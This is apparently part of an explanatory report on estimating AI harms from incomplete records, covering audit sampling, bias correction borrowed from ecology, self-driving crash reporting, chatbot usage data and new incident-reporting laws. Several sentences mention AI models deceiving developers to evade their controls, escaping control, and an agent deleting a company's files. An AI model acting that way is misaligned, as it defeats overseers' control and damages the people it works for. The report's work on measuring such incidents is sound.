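Reviewers can find more harms for the same effort by using software to sort the conversations first. Imagine a million conversations containing 1,000 harms, and a program that flags 10,000 conversations containing 800 of them. Reviewers with time to read 10,000 conversations randomly pick 1,000 of the flagged ones and 9,000 of the rest. On average they find 80 harms in the first group, each counted as 10, and 1.8 in the second, each counted as 110. The estimated total is correct on average, with a standard error of about 170, compared with about 315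 if they had picked all 10,000 at random from the full million. Reading only flagged conversations would miss the other 200 harms. Such misses are a realistic danger. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Reviewers who audit conversations can see what a chatbot wrote but not whether the user acted on it, so measuring injuries would mean following up with users. If reviewers notice mainly blatant harms, which are also the most likely to reach the press, they will overestimate the share of harms that get reported, and the corrected total will be too low. Reading users' conversations also raises privacy concerns that removing names doesn't fully resolve, because attackers can sometimes still identify the users.

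Some harms leave no log that anyone could audit, because people run open-weight models on their own computers. The victim of a deepfake usually isn't the person who made it. Researchers could ask a random sample of the public whether they had suffered such a harm and reported it, as older surveys did for fraud. That would give a reporting rate for each kind of harm, but victims could rarely say which model was involved.

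### Stretching a small audit

Auditing every kind of harm would be expensive, but ecologists have a way to combine a limited survey with a larger set of haphazard records. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (Fithian, Elith and colleagues, 2014) applied it to 36 species of eucalypts and related trees in south-eastern Australia. Botanists had surveyed 32,612 sites and noted which species were present or absent at each. The researchers also had an average of 764 opportunistic records per species, of the sort museums and herbaria hold. They estimated that a tree near Sydney was about 10,000 times as likely to be recorded as one in the more rugged inland areas.

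Their model has one equation for where trees grow and one for where people record them. For AI incidents, let $j$ stand for a kind of harm. The equivalent equations are

$$\log h_j = a_j + \beta_j x \qquad\qquad \log \pi_j = c_j + \gamma x$$

Each kind of harm has its own $\beta_j$, but all of them share the same $\gamma$. The incident records give the slope $\beta_j + \gamma$ for every kind. An audit of one kind gives its $\beta_j$, and subtracting that from the same kind's slope gives $\gamma$. The analyst can then subtract $\gamma$ from the slopes for all the other kinds to get their $\beta_j$. In practice, the software fits all the data together by maximum likelihood, so every survey and set of records contributes to the estimate.

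Models A and B from the discussion of type associations show how this works. The database held 4 privacy harms for each model, along with 10 cases of self-harm for A and 40 for B. Suppose researchers audit the privacy harms and find that 1% of A's and 2% of B's were reported. If B's self-harm cases were also twice as likely to be reported as A's, researchers can correct the self-harm ratio without auditing any conversations about self-harm. Halving the reported ratio of 40 to 10 gives 2, which is correct because B caused 200 cases and A caused 100.

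The method needs the survey and the records to cover the same models and period and to use the same definition of harm. The survey's sample may be uneven, but its findings must not depend on publicity. Botanists can visit more sites near Sydney without bias because they also note where a species is absent. Reviewers could likewise read more conversations from famous chatbots, as long as they also counted the harmless ones.

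The hardest requirement to meet is the shared $\gamma$, which Fithian and colleagues call the proportional bias assumption. Type associations depend on the same product condition, and the same events can violate it. After the lawsuit that tripled reporting of B's self-harm cases, the database would hold 120 of them. Halving the ratio of 12 would then give 6, when the correct ratio is 2.

The assumption was only roughly true of the trees, and the data contradicted it for some species. *Eucalyptus punctata*, for example, had more coastal records than the shared bias could explain. Even so, when a species had little survey data, pooling predicted the results at survey sites left out of the analysis much better than other methods did. Collectors also made more effort to record rare species, so $c_j$ varied. Without a survey of a species, the method can therefore show where it is relatively common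 but not how many trees there are. Similarly, for a kind of harm that nobody had audited, it could compare how common the harm was across models but not estimate the total.

### Crash reports for self-driving cars

The closest thing to a complete register of AI harm covers road crashes. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes that happen while a self-driving or driver-assistance system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives the current number of companies as 106. They must report any such crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle was towed away and many that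 only damaged property.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month but doesn't collect mileage. In May 2026 it declined to start, saying the order is an early-warning system for defects rather than a way to compare technologies.

A legal duty to report also doesn't make reporting equally complete across companies. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, because it learns of more of them. This mostly affects driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and the description of the crash as confidential. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to withholding the descriptions because they help researchers understand how crashes happen.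 Without the software version, an analyst may not be able to assign a value of $x$.

Even good records need a lot of work before anyone can use them to compare companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reduced 3,773 filings on self-driving cars to 2,450 distinct crashes. Companies had also filled in the same fields differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo entered "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who treated only "none" as driverless would count 455 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 and one from another company.

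Severity was hard to compare too. In 791 crashes, only the self-driving car was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Jang attributes this to fleet operators collecting any car that can't resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. In another comparison, 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes, but about 42% of that gap arose because many of the driverless cars were empty. Correcting for missing reports would not remove that part of the gap.

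California requires companies to report the missing denominator, the miles their autonomous vehicles travel. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced this requirement along with expanded collision reporting. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets a monthly schedule for test fleets, starting on August 26, 2026, and a quarterly one for commercial fleets, with the first reports due by September 30. Neither document commits the department to publishing the figures.

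Waymo publishes its own mileage, which had reached 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. Its cars were in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. Police records miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so the human figure is corrected by dividing by 0.68. This raises it from about 2.7 to 3.9, and Waymo's rate is then about 82% lower than the human rate instead of about 73%. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), also corrected for the fact that companies have to report much smaller crashes than human drivers do.

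This is the same calculation as for the two chatbots, but it is much more reliable here. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% is a national estimate with no simple margin of error, and that under-reporting may differ between cities. But even if police had recorded every crash, Waymo's advantage would still be 73%. By contrast, where the reporting rate is around 2%, an error of one percentage point can double the estimated harm.

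Waymo's figures compare one company's cars with human drivers. Correlating a property of driving software with how often harm occurs would require mileage from many companies, and Jang notes that only a few publish it.

### What chatbot companies publish

Chatbot companies have no duty to report usage, their equivalent of mileage. Some voluntarily publish usage and safety figures, such as the OpenAI figures used in the estimate of self-harm conversations. Google had released nothing comparable for Gemini by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

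A count of users is a crude measure of exposure, because someone who sends thousands of messages to a companion app counts the same as someone who asks one question. It also describes a product rather than a model. If a product runs two models with 10 recorded harms each, and one handled 80 million conversations and the other 20 million, the second has four times as many recorded harms per conversation. An analyst who knew only the total of 100 million conversations could not detect this difference.

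More useful figures would give the number of conversations for each model version, by month, country and type of use. Developers already have most of this information. If they also published the results of random audits, analysts could estimate the rate of harmful answers without an incident database. OpenAI's published shares of undesirable answers can't be used for this because they come from deliberately challenging conversations rather than a random sample.

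Mengesha and colleagues think surveys and company data are needed for harms that are too private or diffuse for individual reports to capture. Srivastava and Sah recommend that researchers obtain internal audit data by working with the organisations that use AI systems, which they consider the most direct way to get denominators. They also want those organisations to log failures caught before they caused harm.

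### What the new reporting laws cover

The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used in credit scoring or employment, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk report to the EU AI Office. For high-risk systems, an incident is serious if it involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count as serious incidents. Companies have between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on the harm.

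The European Commission's reporting templates include fields for the product's identification number and software version, the information that public databases most often lack. But the authorities are not required to combine the reports or publish them.

Reports about high-risk systems will also take time to arrive. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for those systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2, 2026.

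California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires only developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about four kinds of event: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a loss of control, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, defines reportable events the same way. Neither law requires the state to publish the reports.

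| Source | Who reports | Harms covered | Public? | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crash order | 106 vehicle companies | Crashes above set thresholds | Yes, with redactions | None |
| California vehicle rules | Companies with state permits | Much the same crashes | No commitment to publish | Miles driven |
| Waymo's website | Waymo, voluntarily | Injury and airbag crashes | Yes | Miles driven |
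| OpenAI's safety figures | OpenAI, voluntarily | Signs of suicidal planning, undesirable answers | Yes | Users, not broken down by model |
| EU AI Act | Providers, and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | No duty to publish | None published |
| California SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic risks, loss of control, security breaches | No duty to publish | None published |
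| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few frontier developers | Same as California | No duty to publish | None published |

The state laws would contribute little to a correlation even if officials published every report, because events this grave should be very rare and a handful of them can't show how harm varies with a model property. The laws could still matter greatly for public safety, since one report of a model escaping its developer's control might justify action.

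Reporting could also be uneven under full compliance. Developers mostly can't see how people use models whose weights they have released, so harms from those models would be less likely to reach the authorities. Manufacturers with poor telemetry report fewer crashes for much the same reason.

### Learning from single events and counting many

People who run incident databases often want reporting to be voluntary and confidential. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies rarely contribute because a detailed account of what went wrong would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. This risk is growing as courts extend product liability to software. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

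McGregor wants the AI field to adopt aviation's blameless culture, in which people report failures because they expect their reports to be used to prevent a repeat rather than to punish them. In the meantime, companies could collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. Governments could begin with security incidents, where sharing information is less contentious. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting.

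This approach makes sense for learning. An engineer who reads one honest account of an AI agent deleting a company's files can look for the same fault elsewhere without knowing how many agents deleted nothing.

Voluntary reporting can make correlations less accurate, because the most careful companies may be the most willing to report. If a careful developer reports half of its 100 incidents and a careless one reports a twentieth of its 400, the database gains 50 records for the first and 20 for the second. It then has more data than before, but wrongly shows the careful developer having more incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. It recommends combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

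One reporting system may not be able to serve both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at nine safety-critical industries and found that systems designed for both are rare. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, and point out that the US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

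Compulsory reporting needs audits. Companies can only report what they know about, so a penalty for failing to report gives them a reason to learn less. Random audits reduce that incentive, because an inspector may find harms that a company chose not to look for. NHTSA already compares companies' filings with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, although these also have gaps.

Comparisons between AI models can work even if some harms go unreported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator, through one main system and at least ten others. If every AI model's harms had at least a 91% chance of being recorded, no model's reporting probability could be more than 1.1 times another's, so uneven reporting could distort the ratio between two models' harms by at most about 10%.
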